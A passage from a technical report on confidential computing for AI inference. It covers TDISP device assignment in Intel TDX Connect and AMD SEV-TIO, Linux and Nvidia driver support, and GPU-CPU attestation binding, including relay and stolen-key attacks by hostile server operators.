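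A GPU in ERROR rejects the VM's trusted requests and must not expose its data. It cannot return directly to RUN; the TSM must first move it to CONFIG_UNLOCKED, and the GPU must erase the VM's data before entering that state. The company would then have to attach the GPU again, repeat the checks and reload its weights. A hostile hypervisor could cause this any number of times, but TDISP does not try to prevent denial of service. Intel leaves device makers to decide how a VM detects that its device has failed.

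The hypervisor can also detach a healthy GPU at any time, for example when the VM shuts down. The TSM sends a stop request, and the GPU must handle any packets still in transit before it unlocks. One of the three flaws in the IDE standard, CVE-2025-9614, concerns packets that arrive after this point.

When the company has finished with the GPU, it asks the hypervisor to detach the device. If the hypervisor falsely reports that it has done so, and the VM reuses the GPU's old buffers for patient records, the GPU could still read those records. Intel therefore tells VM developers to query the TDX module for the interface's state before they release any memory the GPU was using.

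### Remapping the registers after the check

A hypervisor might behave properly during the inspection and attack afterward. For example, once the GPU is in RUN, the driver writes to the doorbell register to announce new work. The hypervisor could try to redirect that write to a card it controls, which could imitate the GPU and report that a job was complete when it had never run.

The driver's write goes through two steps that the hypervisor could try to change. The processor's page tables convert the VM's address into a physical address, and the BARs determine which device responds to that physical address.

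If the hypervisor tries to move the GPU's address window and put its own card at the old address, the GPU either ignores the change or enters the ERROR state, because its BARs are frozen. The hypervisor's card also lacks the IDE keys for the GPU's stream, so it could not decrypt a packet meant for the GPU. On Intel's processors, the TDX module controls the root port settings that affect where packets go.

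Alternatively, the hypervisor might leave the GPU unchanged and redirect the address in the page tables. The device security manager cannot detect this attack, so the interface stays in RUN and the host processor has to stop the attack.

AMD does so by extending the reverse map table to device registers. The instruction a VM uses to validate its memory does not work on registers, so the VM has the secure processor set the validated bit for each register page after inspecting it. If the hypervisor later edits the page's entry in the table, the CPU clears the bit, and the VM's next access causes an exception. If the hypervisor instead points the page tables at another page, the CPU blocks the access because the reverse map table does not assign that page to the VM at that address.

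Intel treats the GPU's registers as private addresses, and only the TDX module can edit their page tables. The module keeps a table that assigns each page of registers to a device interface. The hypervisor can request that the module remove a mapping and create another, but the new mapping stays pending until the VM accepts it. When the VM tries to accept it, the module checks that the page belongs to the right interface.

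In both designs, the doorbell write fails instead of reaching the wrong card, provided the VM approves the register pages while the interface is locked. If the interface were unlocked, the hypervisor could change the BARs between the VM's inspection and its approval.

A hypervisor could also falsify address translations for the memory that the GPU reads. When the GPU requests a block of weights, the IOMMU translates the VM's address into a physical one. A false translation could give the GPU an old copy of the weights, and IDE would not detect the substitution because it protects data only after it leaves memory. Intel and AMD prevent this in different ways.

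### TDX Connect and SEV-TIO

In TDX Connect, the TSM is mainly software. The Linux change *coco/tdx-host* (Gao, 2026) describes the TDX module as "just a blob on the CPU", with no separate hardware device to run it. So Linux developers had to create a virtual device to represent it, whereas AMD's secure processor already appears to the operating system as a PCI device.

Once the VM accepts the GPU, the TDX module connects the IOMMU's trusted tables to the private page tables that the processor cores use for that VM. A given private address therefore always maps to the same page for the GPU and the VM's software, and the hypervisor cannot change the mapping for only one of them.

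The module also has to guard against stale translations in the IOMMU's cache. If the hypervisor reclaimed a page while its old translation was still cached, the GPU could keep using that page after it had been reassigned. Before the hypervisor can free a private page, the module therefore requires it to clear the relevant entries and checks that every IOMMU serving the VM has done so. The module also prevents the hypervisor from blocking any of the VM's pages while a trusted device is attached. The operator then has less freedom to move or reclaim memory, because the VM has to release a private page before the hypervisor can make it shared.

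AMD's design, SEV Trusted I/O (SEV-TIO), puts the TSM in the secure processor's firmware. The firmware keeps a Secure Device Table, which the hypervisor cannot edit. The table's entry for each interface records which VM owns the interface, its privilege level within the VM, and the location of any page tables that the VM supplies for the device.

When a DMA request arrives, the IOMMU uses the sender's ID in the packet header to find the entry. The IDE tag covers the header, so another device cannot use the GPU's ID. The IOMMU then translates the address and checks the reverse map table as if the VM's own software had made the request. The hypervisor still supplies the tables for the final step of the translation, but the check fails if it substitutes a page that does not belong to the VM at that address.

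SEV-TIO also gives the VM a direct way to clear cached translations. Normally, the hypervisor passes a VM's commands to the IOMMU, so a hostile hypervisor could claim to have cleared an entry but leave it in place. AMD requires the VM to use a virtual IOMMU, a set of registers through which the VM can send commands directly to the hardware. The hypervisor could fake these registers, so the VM has to verify and accept the virtual IOMMU much as it does the GPU.

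Intel's approach gives the TDX module more to manage, while AMD reuses a check that already protects the VM's memory. Neither is clearly safer, because both add complex code to a component that the VM already had to trust, and a mistake in that code could give the wrong device access to private memory. Both companies' documents describe intended behavior. AMD's 2023 white paper presents its contents as design goals, and Intel labels its June 2025 specification preliminary.

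Both designs also require the VM to trust the GPU more. With a bounce buffer, a faulty or compromised GPU gets only the data the driver sends it, but with direct access it may also be able to read other private pages, including data the company never meant to put on the GPU. AMD lets the VM supply page tables that could limit this access, but the VM's software has to set them up carefully.

Some devices also use a PCIe feature called Address Translation Services to cache address translations and send the IOMMU addresses they have already translated. A compromised device could abuse this to skip the checks. Intel says the TDX module may refuse to enable the feature for external devices such as GPU cards unless the host has another way to control their access.

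### Which parts work in late 2026

Direct access requires support in the host processor, the GPU, the host's operating system, the VM's operating system and Nvidia's driver. By late 2026, hardware support was further along than software support.

Nvidia advertises Blackwell as its first GPU generation capable of TEE-I/O, the industry's name for TDISP combined with IDE. On the host side, AMD's EPYC 9005 and Intel's Xeon 6 processors appear in the vendors' notices about the IDE flaws, which implies they include IDE. But Nvidia also supports older hosts. Of the four processor families it lists for the first release of Confidential Containers, only Intel's Granite Rapids, part of the Xeon 6 line, appears in those notices. An architecture that must run on all four cannot depend on TDISP. Even a server with B200s may lack the feature, as Asad and Grunseid's did.

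#### Linux

Linux developers divided the work into four stages, listed in *Implement SEV-TIO PCIe TDISP (phase2)* (Kardashevskiy, 2026). By mid-2026, only link encryption was in a released kernel, and only for AMD.

| Stage | Progress by mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| Link encryption, set up by the host | AMD: in Linux 6.19, February 2026. Intel: patches in March 2026, aimed at Linux 7.1 |
| Locking and accepting a device | AMD: patches in February 2026. Arm: draft patches in April 2026 |
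| Private DMA and registers, with host support | Developers still debating the host interface in May and June 2026 |
| Checking certificates and measurements | Last stage of the shared plan, though Arm's draft includes some checks |

The code added in Linux 6.19 includes only link encryption for AMD and a skeleton for the later stages, according to *PCIe Link Encryption and Device Authentication* (Williams, 2025), the request to add it to Linux. A server's owner can use it to authenticate a card and hinder someone tapping the bus, but a VM cannot yet use it to admit the card to private memory. KernelNewbies' *Linux 6.19* (2026) makes the feature sound more complete than it was by describing it as encrypting traffic between confidential VMs and devices.

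Williams also gives two reasons why Linux has the TSM install the keys, although the host's driver could in principle do it. First, a confidential VM will later rely on the TSM to attest to the device, and the VM could not trust keys that came from the host. Second, only one of the processor architectures has a published way for an operating system to put keys in the root port.

Intel's support took longer. In November 2025, Williams reported that the Intel and Arm code depended on other work that would not be ready for Linux 6.19. In February 2026, Intel's specification for communication between VMs and the hypervisor under TDX Connect was still a draft (Intel, 2026). Xu posted Intel's link encryption patches in March and called the goal of including them in Linux 7.1 "quite aggressive". In May, developers accepted Gao's virtual device, which the patches build on, into a branch for TDX code.

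Kardashevskiy's February patches add the VM's side of the process for AMD. An administrator inside the VM writes to one file to lock the device and to another to accept it, then loads the device's driver. The patches also stop Linux from forcing an accepted device to use SWIOTLB, the kernel's general-purpose bounce buffer. They leave for the final stage the certificates and measurements that the company would need to detect a fake GPU, so on their own they would let a VM accept a device without proof of its identity.

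*coco/TSM* (Kumar K.V, 2026) describes Arm's draft patches, which include more of the verification. They compare the evidence supplied by the host with digests from Arm's trusted firmware, check the register mappings in the interface report, and enable DMA only if attestation succeeds.

The host also needs a way to pass a VM's TDISP requests to the TSM. In May, Williams, by then at Nvidia, was still discussing with AMD and Arm developers whether their platforms should share a set of commands. In June, Williams observed that only the commands to enable and disable DMA seemed specific to a single architecture, AMD's.

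Linux's main TDISP file did not change between November 2025 and a test version of Linux 7.2, according to its change history (*kernel/linux.git/drivers/pci/tsm.c, branch v7.2-rc5*, 2025). The code can attach a device to a VM and relay the VM's messages to the TSM, but it lacks the functions a VM would use to lock and accept a device. Later kernels may have added them. AMD publishes its own version of Linux with more of the host code, so a company willing to run unfinished software could get further than the standard kernel allows.

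#### Nvidia's driver and rented GPUs

Nvidia's driver would also have to change. It allocates its own bounce buffers, so removing the kernel's restrictions on an accepted device would not be enough to make the driver use private memory.

Gu and colleagues found that driver version 590 still supported only bounce buffers. NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes listed the minimum host kernels as Linux 6.11 for AMD and a modified version of 6.12 for Intel. The standard versions of both kernels predate Linux's support for link encryption, so NVIDIA did not require even the first stage of TDISP.

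A cloud provider could build its own hypervisor and kernel without waiting for Linux, but Nvidia's driver and firmware would still have to support direct access. A customer who rents a confidential H100 or B200 in late 2026 should therefore expect weights and prompts to go through encrypted bounce buffers unless the provider and Nvidia both document support for TDISP on that system.

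## Proving that the CPU and the GPU belong together

Encrypted bounce buffers protect the medical-records company's weights only if a genuine GPU in confidential mode holds the other copy of the session keys. The company cannot observe this from outside, so it relies on two attestation reports, one from the GPU and one from the host processor. Each report covers only one of the two devices, so the company also needs evidence that they are connected.

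### The GPU's report

Nvidia burns a unique device identity key into every GPU during manufacturing and says the chip never exposes it to software, firmware or the host. The GPU signs its reports with a separate key pair, the attestation key. Gu and colleagues, who extracted the reports and certificates from an H100, explain that the GPU derives this key pair from a fused secret and measurements (hashes) of its firmware. Different firmware would therefore produce a different attestation key. The identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key.

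Five certificates connect a report to Nvidia, each vouching for the next:

root → model → provisioner → device identity → attestation

The GPU supplies the last two certificates in the chain, and the driver in the VM supplies the other three. A compromised driver could supply a false root certificate, so the verifier, the program that checks the evidence, replaces it with its own copy. It then checks the signatures along the chain and asks Nvidia's revocation service whether any certificate has been revoked. Each query includes a random number that the service must return, so nobody can replay a "good" answer from before a revocation.

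The verifier then requests the report. It contains 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. It also contains a block of data that identifies the versions of the driver and the card's stored firmware. For each version, the verifier downloads a signed file of allowed hashes from Nvidia. It checks the files' own certificates, then compares the records with the allowed values. If a record doesn't match, the GPU fails attestation.

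GPU attestation can fail without any tampering. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* warns that it may fail because of a mismatch in record 9, and that Google and Nvidia are working on a fix. A successful attestation shows that the GPU runs firmware that Nvidia has released, but outsiders cannot check that firmware for flaws because it is closed.

### The host processor's report

The confidential VM's report comes from a separate system with its own keys. On AMD's processors, the secure processor signs the report, and the VM can include data of its choice when it requests one.

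Intel's process has more steps. *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), an evaluation by the Greek security company CENSUS, describes them in detail. The VM first gets a report that only components on the same machine can verify. It passes this report to the quoting enclave, a small program that Intel signs and that runs outside the VM under SGX, Intel's older protection for individual programs. The quoting enclave turns the report into a quote and signs it with a key derived from a secret in the chip. A second enclave certifies that key with another key, whose certificate leads back to Intel's root certificate. The cloud provider runs both enclaves but should not be able to read their keys.

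Four parts of the quote matter most to a customer.

| Part of the quote | Contents |
|---|---|
| MRSEAM | Hash of the TDX module |
| MRTD | Hash of the VM's initial contents, usually its virtual firmware |
| RTMR0 to RTMR3 | Hashes added as the VM boots and runs |
| REPORTDATA | 64 bytes that the VM chooses |

Intel keeps a copy of one of the chip's root secrets and can derive the key that certifies quotes. CENSUS points out that Intel could therefore sign a false quote without breaking the certificate chain, though CENSUS considers this unlikely. Nvidia has similar power over GPU reports because it could issue a certificate to a fake GPU.

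### The order at start-up

The VM and the GPU set up their encrypted session before anyone attests the GPU.

1. The VM boots, and the host TEE records hashes of its firmware and software.
2. Nvidia's driver starts the GPU's firmware and opens the SPDM session, from which both sides derive their session keys.
3. Software in the VM requests the GPU's certificates and report, and either checks them or sends them to a verification service.
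4. If the GPU passes, software in the VM marks it as ready, and the driver begins to accept work.
5. The company checks the evidence and sends the key that decrypts its weights.

This normally happens once, when the workload starts, so attestation does not slow down individual prompts.

Asad and Grunseid describe a different order, in which the GPU releases its session keys only after attestation succeeds. Gu and colleagues, who intercepted the driver, report instead that the session is set up before attestation, as does Nvidia's white paper on the H100. Alibaba Cloud describes the driver setting up the encrypted channel during initialization. Having keys before attestation is safe as long as the VM sends no secrets until the GPU has passed attestation.

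The VM controls the ready flag in step 4. Nvidia states that its current attestation software does not set the flag automatically, so the user or a management program has to run a command to set it. On Google Cloud, someone has to run the command again after every reboot. The command does not require proof that the GPU passed attestation, and CENSUS notes that the ready state does not appear in the GPU's report.

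An intruder with administrator rights in the VM could set the GPU's ready flag without checking the GPU. The flag helps prevent an uncompromised VM from using an unchecked GPU by mistake, but it gives a remote customer no evidence that the VM did the check. The customer has to know what software the VM is running to have that evidence.

### A genuine report from the wrong machine

A GPU report is authentic if a real Nvidia GPU signed it, and fresh if the GPU signed it in response to the current request. Binding is cryptographic evidence that the report and the confidential VM presenting it belong to the same working system. A report can be authentic and fresh without being bound to that VM.

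Suppose the operator has two servers. Server A runs software the operator controls and has a GPU with confidential mode switched off. Server B has a genuine H100 in confidential mode. The company sends server A a nonce (a fresh random number) and asks for a GPU report that includes it. Server A forwards the nonce to server B, whose GPU signs a report that includes it. Server A then returns that report as its own.

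| The company's check | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The certificates lead to Nvidia's root | Pass | Server B's GPU is genuine |
| Nvidia has not revoked any of them | Pass | Nobody has reported a problem with that GPU |
| The signature is valid | Pass | Server B's GPU signed the report |
| The nonce matches | Pass | Server B's GPU received the company's nonce |
| The 64 measurements match | Pass | Server B's GPU runs approved firmware in confidential mode |

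If the company relies on these checks and sends its weights, server A can load them onto the unprotected GPU, where the operator can copy them.

The nonce proves that a GPU signed the report after the company chose the number, so the report is not an old recording. It does not show which computer passed the number on or which one contains the GPU. Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, a list of everything its verifier reports, defines a nonce match only as agreement with the value given to the GPU when it produced the report. The list has an optional entry for the GPU's connections to NVSwitches, but no entry identifies a confidential VM.

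Putting the VM's identity into the nonce would not help. If the company replaced the random number with a hash of that number and the VM's public key, server A could forward the hash just as easily, because the GPU signs any nonce it receives.

The company would normally detect the attack through the host's report, because server A cannot produce a valid quote for a VM running the expected software. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues forged Intel quotes to get past this check, then presented a GPU report from another computer as their own.

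A relay gains the operator much less if the VM is genuine and runs trustworthy software. The hypervisor could show the VM a fake card and relay SPDM messages between the driver and server B's GPU. But the driver would agree on session keys with that GPU, so the weights would go to a genuine GPU and the fake card would receive only ciphertext. To read the weights, the fake card would need a signing key that Nvidia has certified.

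The session keys therefore connect the VM to a particular GPU, but the company cannot see them. It has only two reports, and neither identifies the session.

### Ways to close the gap

Nvidia could make the GPU's firmware include a hash of the SPDM key exchange in each signed report, and the VM could put the same hash in the REPORTDATA field of its quote. If the hashes matched, the company would know that the GPU and the VM had taken part in the same exchange. The GPU would have to compute the hash itself, since a value supplied by the requester would prove no more than a nonce does. This method still assumes that the host TEE keeps the session keys secret and that nobody can forge its quotes. Nvidia's published list of claims does not include such a hash.

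Alternatively, the GPU could identify the VM in its report. It would first have to verify the VM's own report from AMD or Intel, because otherwise it could only repeat what the software on the other end had sent. Both the GPU and the company would then accept a forged host report.

*PRA-TLS* (2026) describes a related test for protected programs on CPUs. Two such programs on the same machine can derive the same secret key, so one can decrypt a nonce that the other encrypted. If an attacker relays the request to another machine, the program there derives a different key and decryption fails. A GPU and a CPU from different companies share no built-in secret, but a test based on their session keys could serve the same purpose.

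#### Checking from inside the VM

Customers can already have the VM check the GPU and then verify the VM's software themselves. The company prepares a VM image that attests the GPU before requesting the key to the weights. The company then releases the key only to a VM whose quote contains the expected hashes. In the setup in Nvidia's *GPU Operator with Confidential Containers and Kata*, for example, the VM runs Nvidia's verifier before it starts any of the customer's containers. *PAL*M* (2026), a design for proving properties of AI models, also requires the VM to obtain evidence from its GPU.

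This approach relies on the host TEE to measure the software correctly, prevent the operator from altering it afterward, and keep its signing keys secret. If the TEE fails at any of these, the operator can skip the GPU check and still appear to have passed it.

The measurements also have to cover Nvidia's driver. CENSUS explains that the GPU's report includes hashes of the firmware that the driver loads, but not of the driver. A malicious driver could interfere with the key exchange while the GPU continued to produce valid reports. CENSUS recommends extending the VM's measurements to the driver with Linux features such as dm-verity, which checks each block of a disk against known hashes.

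Some systems put the GPU's evidence inside the host's report. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) places it in the quote's user-data field and describes the result as a single cryptographic proof. The field is only 64 bytes, so it can hold a hash of the GPU report but not the report itself. The hash shows that the VM had the report when it requested the quote. But software in the VM could have supplied a report from server B, so the company still has to know what that software does. The system also requires later attestation requests to come from the same IP address. This makes the VM harder to move, but the operator may be able to route another machine's traffic through that address.

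#### Checking through TDISP

Under TDISP, the host's TEE security manager (TSM) would help prove that the CPU and GPU belong together by installing the IDE keys at both ends of the link. If the hypervisor forwarded the SPDM messages to server B, the GPU there would receive the keys, so the GPU in server A could not decrypt any packets. The VM would still make its own checks before admitting the GPU.

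This assumes that the TSM, the root port and the tables that control DMA all work correctly, so it requires trust in more of the host processor than the bounce buffer does. The company also needs the VM's report to know that the software in the VM inspected the GPU before accepting it.

None of these methods shows where the server is. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by tying a VM's report to hardware in a known data center.

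### Services that combine the reports

Customers can send both reports to a service instead of checking them separately. Intel (2026) calls its version composite attestation. A program in the VM collects a TDX quote and evidence from up to eight GPUs, then sends both to Intel Trust Authority, Intel's verification service. Intel checks the quote and forwards the GPU evidence to the Nvidia Remote Attestation Service, which returns a signed token with its results. Intel verifies that token, places it inside its own token, and signs the result.

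The customer gets one token with an overall result for the GPUs and details for each card. If Nvidia's service is unavailable, Intel issues no token. Intel can also run Nvidia's verifier itself, but still needs Nvidia's servers for reference values and revocation checks.

By itself, a combined token shows that a VM and a GPU both passed attestation, but not that they share a session. Intel collects the two sets of evidence independently, and according to its documentation, the GPU can be in a local or remote server as long as the GPU's driver runs on that server. The customer still has to trust that the software in the VM collected the evidence from the right GPU.

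Unlike Intel, Nvidia says in its account of confidential inference that its own service checks a bundle combining the GPU's report with the CPU's measurements. Intel's description is probably the better guide to how composite attestation works on Intel hosts, because it is more detailed and fits Nvidia's list of claims, which contains no CPU measurements.

In *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft, Intel and Nvidia propose a common token format for confidential VMs with Nvidia GPUs on Microsoft's Azure cloud. An optional field records whether all the components are provably bound to each other, as "true", "false" or "unknown". Under the draft, customers are expected to release secrets only if the verifier has established that the components are bound. The draft does not specify how the verifier should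 establish this, so a "true" is only as reliable as the verifier's method.

The draft also includes a field that records the purpose of the GPU's report. A GPU can answer attestation requests from the operator's management system as well as from a VM, and it may use either bounce buffers or TDISP. The field is meant to stop someone from using a report made for one purpose as evidence for another.

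Kostal and colleagues assume that the system does not change after attestation. If the operator adds a GPU to a running VM, the old token no longer describes the system, so the platform has to block such changes or attest everything again. They also assume that GPUs do not share confidential data over NVLink, which excludes models spread across several GPUs.

Customers should read more than a token's overall verdict, or they could miss warnings in other fields. In the draft's sample token, which is only an illustration, the TDX part has the favorable status "affirming" even though another field lists the platform's security version as out of date.

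### The CENSUS evaluation on Google Cloud

CENSUS tested attestation in April 2025 on early-access Google Cloud machines with Intel processors and H100 GPUs. The separate CPU and GPU checks worked largely as expected. Intel's composite attestation method did not work on these machines because of compatibility problems, so CENSUS linked the two checks itself.

1. The customer's program sends a nonce to a server program in the VM. The server creates a key pair and a TLS certificate, then requests a quote with the nonce and a hash of the certificate in its REPORTDATA field.
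2. The customer checks the quote's signature, measurements, nonce and certificate hash.
3. The customer opens an encrypted connection and confirms that the server is using the same certificate.
4. The server chooses a second nonce, confirms that the GPU is in full confidential mode and marked as ready, and attests it.
5. The server returns the GPU's token. The customer validates it with Nvidia's service, then uploads the workload through the same server.

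The certificate hash ties the connection to the VM. If the operator redirected the customer to another machine, that machine would lack the certificate's private key, which stays inside the VM. The link between the VM and the GPU is weaker because it depends on the server program. That program chooses the second nonce, so the customer cannot independently check that the GPU's report is fresh. A modified server program could return a token from a GPU elsewhere, and the customer could detect the change only from the VM's measurements.

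CENSUS could verify only some of those measurements. It reproduced the hash of the VM's virtual firmware with a Google tool, although Google does not publish the firmware's source code. It calculated the expected value of RTMR1 in advance, and the measured value matched, but it did not do the same for RTMR0. It rebuilt Intel's quoting enclave from source and got the right hash, but found no official way to do this for the TDX module. A script installed the GPU drivers when the VM first booted, so measurements of the boot process alone probably did not cover them.

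CENSUS also tried Intel Trust Authority for the quote alone and found a bug, which it reported to Intel. CENSUS advises customers to compare the values in each token with the original quote. A customer who skips this step trusts the service's answer instead of the hardware evidence. By June 2026, Intel listed composite attestation as working on customers' own hardware and with certain unnamed cloud providers.

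## How the GPU's guarantees depend on the host processor

If a server's operator breaks the host TEE, the medical-records company can lose its data even though the GPU works as Nvidia intended. The confidential VM handles the same data as the GPU and controls what the GPU does with it, so Gu and colleagues count the VM as a critical part of the GPU's own TCB.

### The argument and its premises

The argument for this dependence has five premises, all of them about Nvidia's current design:

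1. The VM's private memory holds a copy of the session keys.
2. Prompts and weights are in the VM as plaintext before they go to the GPU, and answers are there as plaintext afterward.
3. The VM has full authority to configure the GPU and give it work.
4. The VM checks the GPU's attestation report or passes it to someone who does.
5. A remote customer can normally reach the GPU only through the VM.

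An operator who can read or control the VM can therefore get the company's data without attacking the GPU. The premises behind this conclusion vary in certainty and importance.

An attacker who reads the VM's private memory at the right moment can steal a prompt without the session keys, because the company's application decrypts each prompt there before Nvidia's driver encrypts it again for the GPU. Weights are a little safer, because the application can erase the VM's copy once the GPU has them. An attacker who gets in after that will find only prompts and answers.

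The session keys would let that attacker recover the weights anyway. The hypervisor can save the contents of the bounce buffers while the model loads, then decrypt them if it later reads the copy engines' keys from the VM's memory. Nertney and Mandakolathur mention that Nvidia's software can replace an encryption key during a session and that users can change when this happens. Frequent replacement would limit how much the attacker could decrypt, as long as the driver erases the old keys.

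Stolen session keys could also give the attacker control of the GPU. The keys are symmetric, so anyone who can use them to check a message can also create one. The hypervisor can already write to the shared memory from which the GPU takes its commands. With the right keys and counter values, it could in principle order a copy engine to encrypt part of the protected region into shared memory, and then decrypt the result itself. The firewalls would not stop this, because they allow the copy engines to move data out of the protected region. A host flaw that only reveals memory could therefore let the operator send commands to the GPU. Gu and colleagues do not report trying such an attack, and the attacker would have to keep the counters in step with the driver's.

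The GPU executes commands from the driver inside the VM, so an attacker who can run code there can swap the weights, change a kernel or copy out the results without forging anything. Nvidia could not easily remove the driver's control, since some software has to allocate the GPU's memory and submit its work.

The premise about attestation is weaker, because a compromised VM cannot forge the GPU's report. It can only skip the check or pass on a report from a different GPU. The last premise reflects Nvidia's design choice, and designs for other accelerators do not need it.

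### Three kinds of host failure

An attacker who breaks a host TEE may gain one or more of three abilities:

- **Reading private memory.** The VM's software keeps running correctly, but the attacker can see its data and keys.
- **Altering private memory or execution.** The attacker may see nothing at first. But changing one branch in the VM's code could make it skip the GPU check or write plaintext to shared memory.
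- **Signing with the host's attestation key.** A thief who has only this key cannot read the memory of any running VM, but can sign false reports about what a machine is running.

According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, Nvidia requires AMD hosts to support SEV, AMD's original memory encryption, but only recommends SEV-SNP, which adds protection against altered memory. Elsewhere in their white paper, however, they describe confidential mode as relying on SEV-SNP. Customers should insist on SEV-SNP, because without it the hypervisor can tamper with the VM that controls the GPU.

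The table treats each failure separately. For TDISP, it assumes that Nvidia's driver would protect data and commands with IDE instead of its own session keys, which Nvidia has not confirmed.

| Host failure | Design | Confidentiality | Integrity | Remote customer's evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker reads private memory | Bounce buffer | Lost for data in the VM and for recorded transfers | At risk, because the session keys can authenticate false commands | Still valid, but does not reveal the leak |
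| Attacker reads private memory | TDISP | Lost for data in the VM, including buffers the GPU uses | Holds on the link, because the IDE keys are not in the VM's memory | Still valid, but does not reveal the leak |
| Attacker alters private memory or execution | Bounce buffer | Lost if the altered software copies data out | Lost | Startup hashes still match |
| Attacker alters private memory or execution | TDISP | Lost in the same way, or if the VM admits a malicious device | Lost | Startup hashes still match |
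| Attacker steals the attestation key | Bounce buffer | Holds in genuine VMs, lost for secrets sent to an impostor | Holds in genuine VMs, absent in an impostor | Worthless |
| Attacker steals the attestation key | TDISP | As with the bounce buffer | As with the bounce buffer | Worthless, because an impostor can also claim to have done the TDISP checks |

The host TEE mostly measures software as it starts. If an attacker changes the code in memory afterward, a new report will contain the same hashes as before.

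One failure often leads to another. The VM's private memory may hold an administrator's password or the private key for its TLS certificate. An attacker who reads the password can log in and change the software, and one who reads the TLS key can impersonate the VM to customers. On Intel's processors, the enclaves that sign quotes also depend on memory encryption to hide their keys. Chuang and colleagues obtained a signing key by defeating that encryption.

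### One stolen key and many false machines

A signature shows that the signer has a certain key, but not which computer the signer used. Chuang and colleagues extracted a key from an Intel machine that Intel's status check rated up to date. They could then sign reports on any processor, with no TEE protecting the workload.

Suppose the operator of the company's server has such a key from an older machine. The company sends a nonce and asks for a quote. The operator writes a quote containing the hashes of the company's approved VM image, the nonce and a hash of the server's TLS certificate, then signs it with the key. The certificate chain leads to Intel because the key is real. The operator adds a GPU report relayed from a genuine H100, and the company sends the decryption key for its weights to an ordinary computer.

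An operator who breaks one server can fake any number of others by copying its key. All the fakes would present the same chip's certificate. Intel could revoke that certificate if it learned of the theft, but an operator who used the key sparingly would give Intel little reason to investigate. Customers can also accept only particular CPUs that they know are in secure locations, which Chuang and colleagues say some services have begun to do.

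A genuine VM already running elsewhere is not directly harmed, since its memory and session keys are still secret. But its future customers can no longer use a valid quote to tell whether they have reached that VM or a fake.

### What survives

The GPU rejects unsigned firmware and keeps its identity key inside the chip even without a working host TEE. An operator who controls the whole host therefore cannot make a counterfeit card that passes as a genuine Nvidia GPU.

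Link encryption still protects traffic from anyone who has not broken the host. A technician with a bus analyzer would capture only ciphertext. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that the keys exist only until the VM shuts down or the GPU resets, so an attacker who recorded an earlier session and breaks the host today should find no key to decrypt it, provided that both sides erased their copies.

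The card itself is not permanently compromised. After a reset that wipes its memory, its owner could move it to an uncompromised server, where a new customer could attest it and use it normally.

However, a broken host gives the operator more ways to attack the GPU. Gu and colleagues note that published attacks on Nvidia GPUs, including cache side channels and code injection, typically assume that the attacker shares the victim's environment and has direct access to the GPU. A sound confidential VM keeps the operator out of that position.

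### The objection from the GPU's root of trust

A flaw in an AMD or Intel processor can affect the GPU's guarantees, even though the GPU has its own identity key, verified startup, firewalls and encryption hardware. Two hypothetical servers illustrate why.

In the first server, the GPU works correctly, but the operator can read the VM's private memory. The GPU starts with signed firmware, agrees on keys with the genuine driver and passes attestation. It decrypts the weights into the protected region and blocks every attempt to read them through its BAR windows. But the operator reads the patients' details in each prompt, and each answer, from the VM's memory. The GPU's root of trust proves that the GPU is genuine, but doesn't prove that the software at the other end of the session is safe from the operator. Gu and colleagues describe the VM verifying the GPU, but not the GPU verifying the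 VM.

In the second server, the host TEE is flawless, but a bug in the GPU's signed firmware lets the operator read the protected region, including the weights and whatever prompts the GPU is processing. The host cannot prevent this because the data has already left its control. With bounce buffers, though, the operator can read only what the driver sent to the GPU. The company's database passwords and the records it never gave to the model are still safe in private memory.

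So the company needs both chips to work, but a host failure exposes more than a GPU failure does. For data that both chips handle as plaintext:

P(data stays secret) ≤ the smaller of P(host protection holds) and P(GPU protection holds)

A better GPU cannot raise this limit above the level that the host sets.

TDISP would make the second server less secure, because the faulty GPU might also reach the VM's other private pages. AMD lets the VM limit that access, but Intel's 2023 specification for the first version of TDX Connect does not. Under that version, the VM would have to trust the GPU with all of the VM's private memory.

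### Sending data straight to the GPU

The GPU's guarantees would depend less on the host processor if customers could encrypt data for the GPU itself. The GPU could create a key pair and include the public key in its signed report. A customer would check the report, encrypt its model weights and prompts with that key, and send them through the server without trusting any software there. The GPU would decrypt the data in its protected region and encrypt each answer for the customer.

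*Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2022) describes a prototype accelerator that does not need a TEE on the host. It adds a root of trust and encryption engines to an AI chip made by Graphcore, and customers release their data keys only after checking a report on the chip and its task. The additions took up less than 1 percent of the chip and slowed training by less than 5 percent on a development board. The prototype still had physical weak points, because its root of trust was a separate chip and the links between accelerators were not encrypted.

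That design depends on Graphcore's compiler, which decides in advance what every core will do and when data will move, so the customer can approve the entire computation before it starts. On a GPU, the driver and other host software direct the work as it runs. Vaswani and colleagues conclude that GPU users must trust this software to some extent if they want correct results.

The driver's control of the GPU also threatens secrecy, even if the company encrypts its weights so that only the GPU can read them. A hostile driver could wait until the GPU had decrypted the weights, then instruct a copy engine to send them out encrypted under a session key that the driver knows. To prevent this, the GPU would also have to check its commands and release the data only if it is encrypted for the customer.

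Dhar, Thorens and colleagues (2024), in *Ascend-CC*, dealt with this on Huawei's Ascend 910A, an AI accelerator that receives its work from the host as a list of tasks. They changed the chip's firmware but not its hardware. A protected run has four main steps:

1. The customers send the model and data in encrypted form, and the host places them in the accelerator's memory.
2. The accelerator removes the host's access to that memory, and only then decrypts them.
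3. It checks the list of tasks and their code before it runs them, in case the host has added one that copies data out.
4. It encrypts the results before it gives the host access to that memory again.

With inputs of about 2,000 tokens, this slowed an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model by 0.028 percent and a 125-million-parameter model by 0.91 percent. The tests were small by commercial standards, and the accelerator's 32 gigabytes of memory were too little for a 70-billion-parameter model. Dhar and colleagues excluded side channels from their threat model. They expect the approach to carry over to GPUs, which also run lists of tasks.

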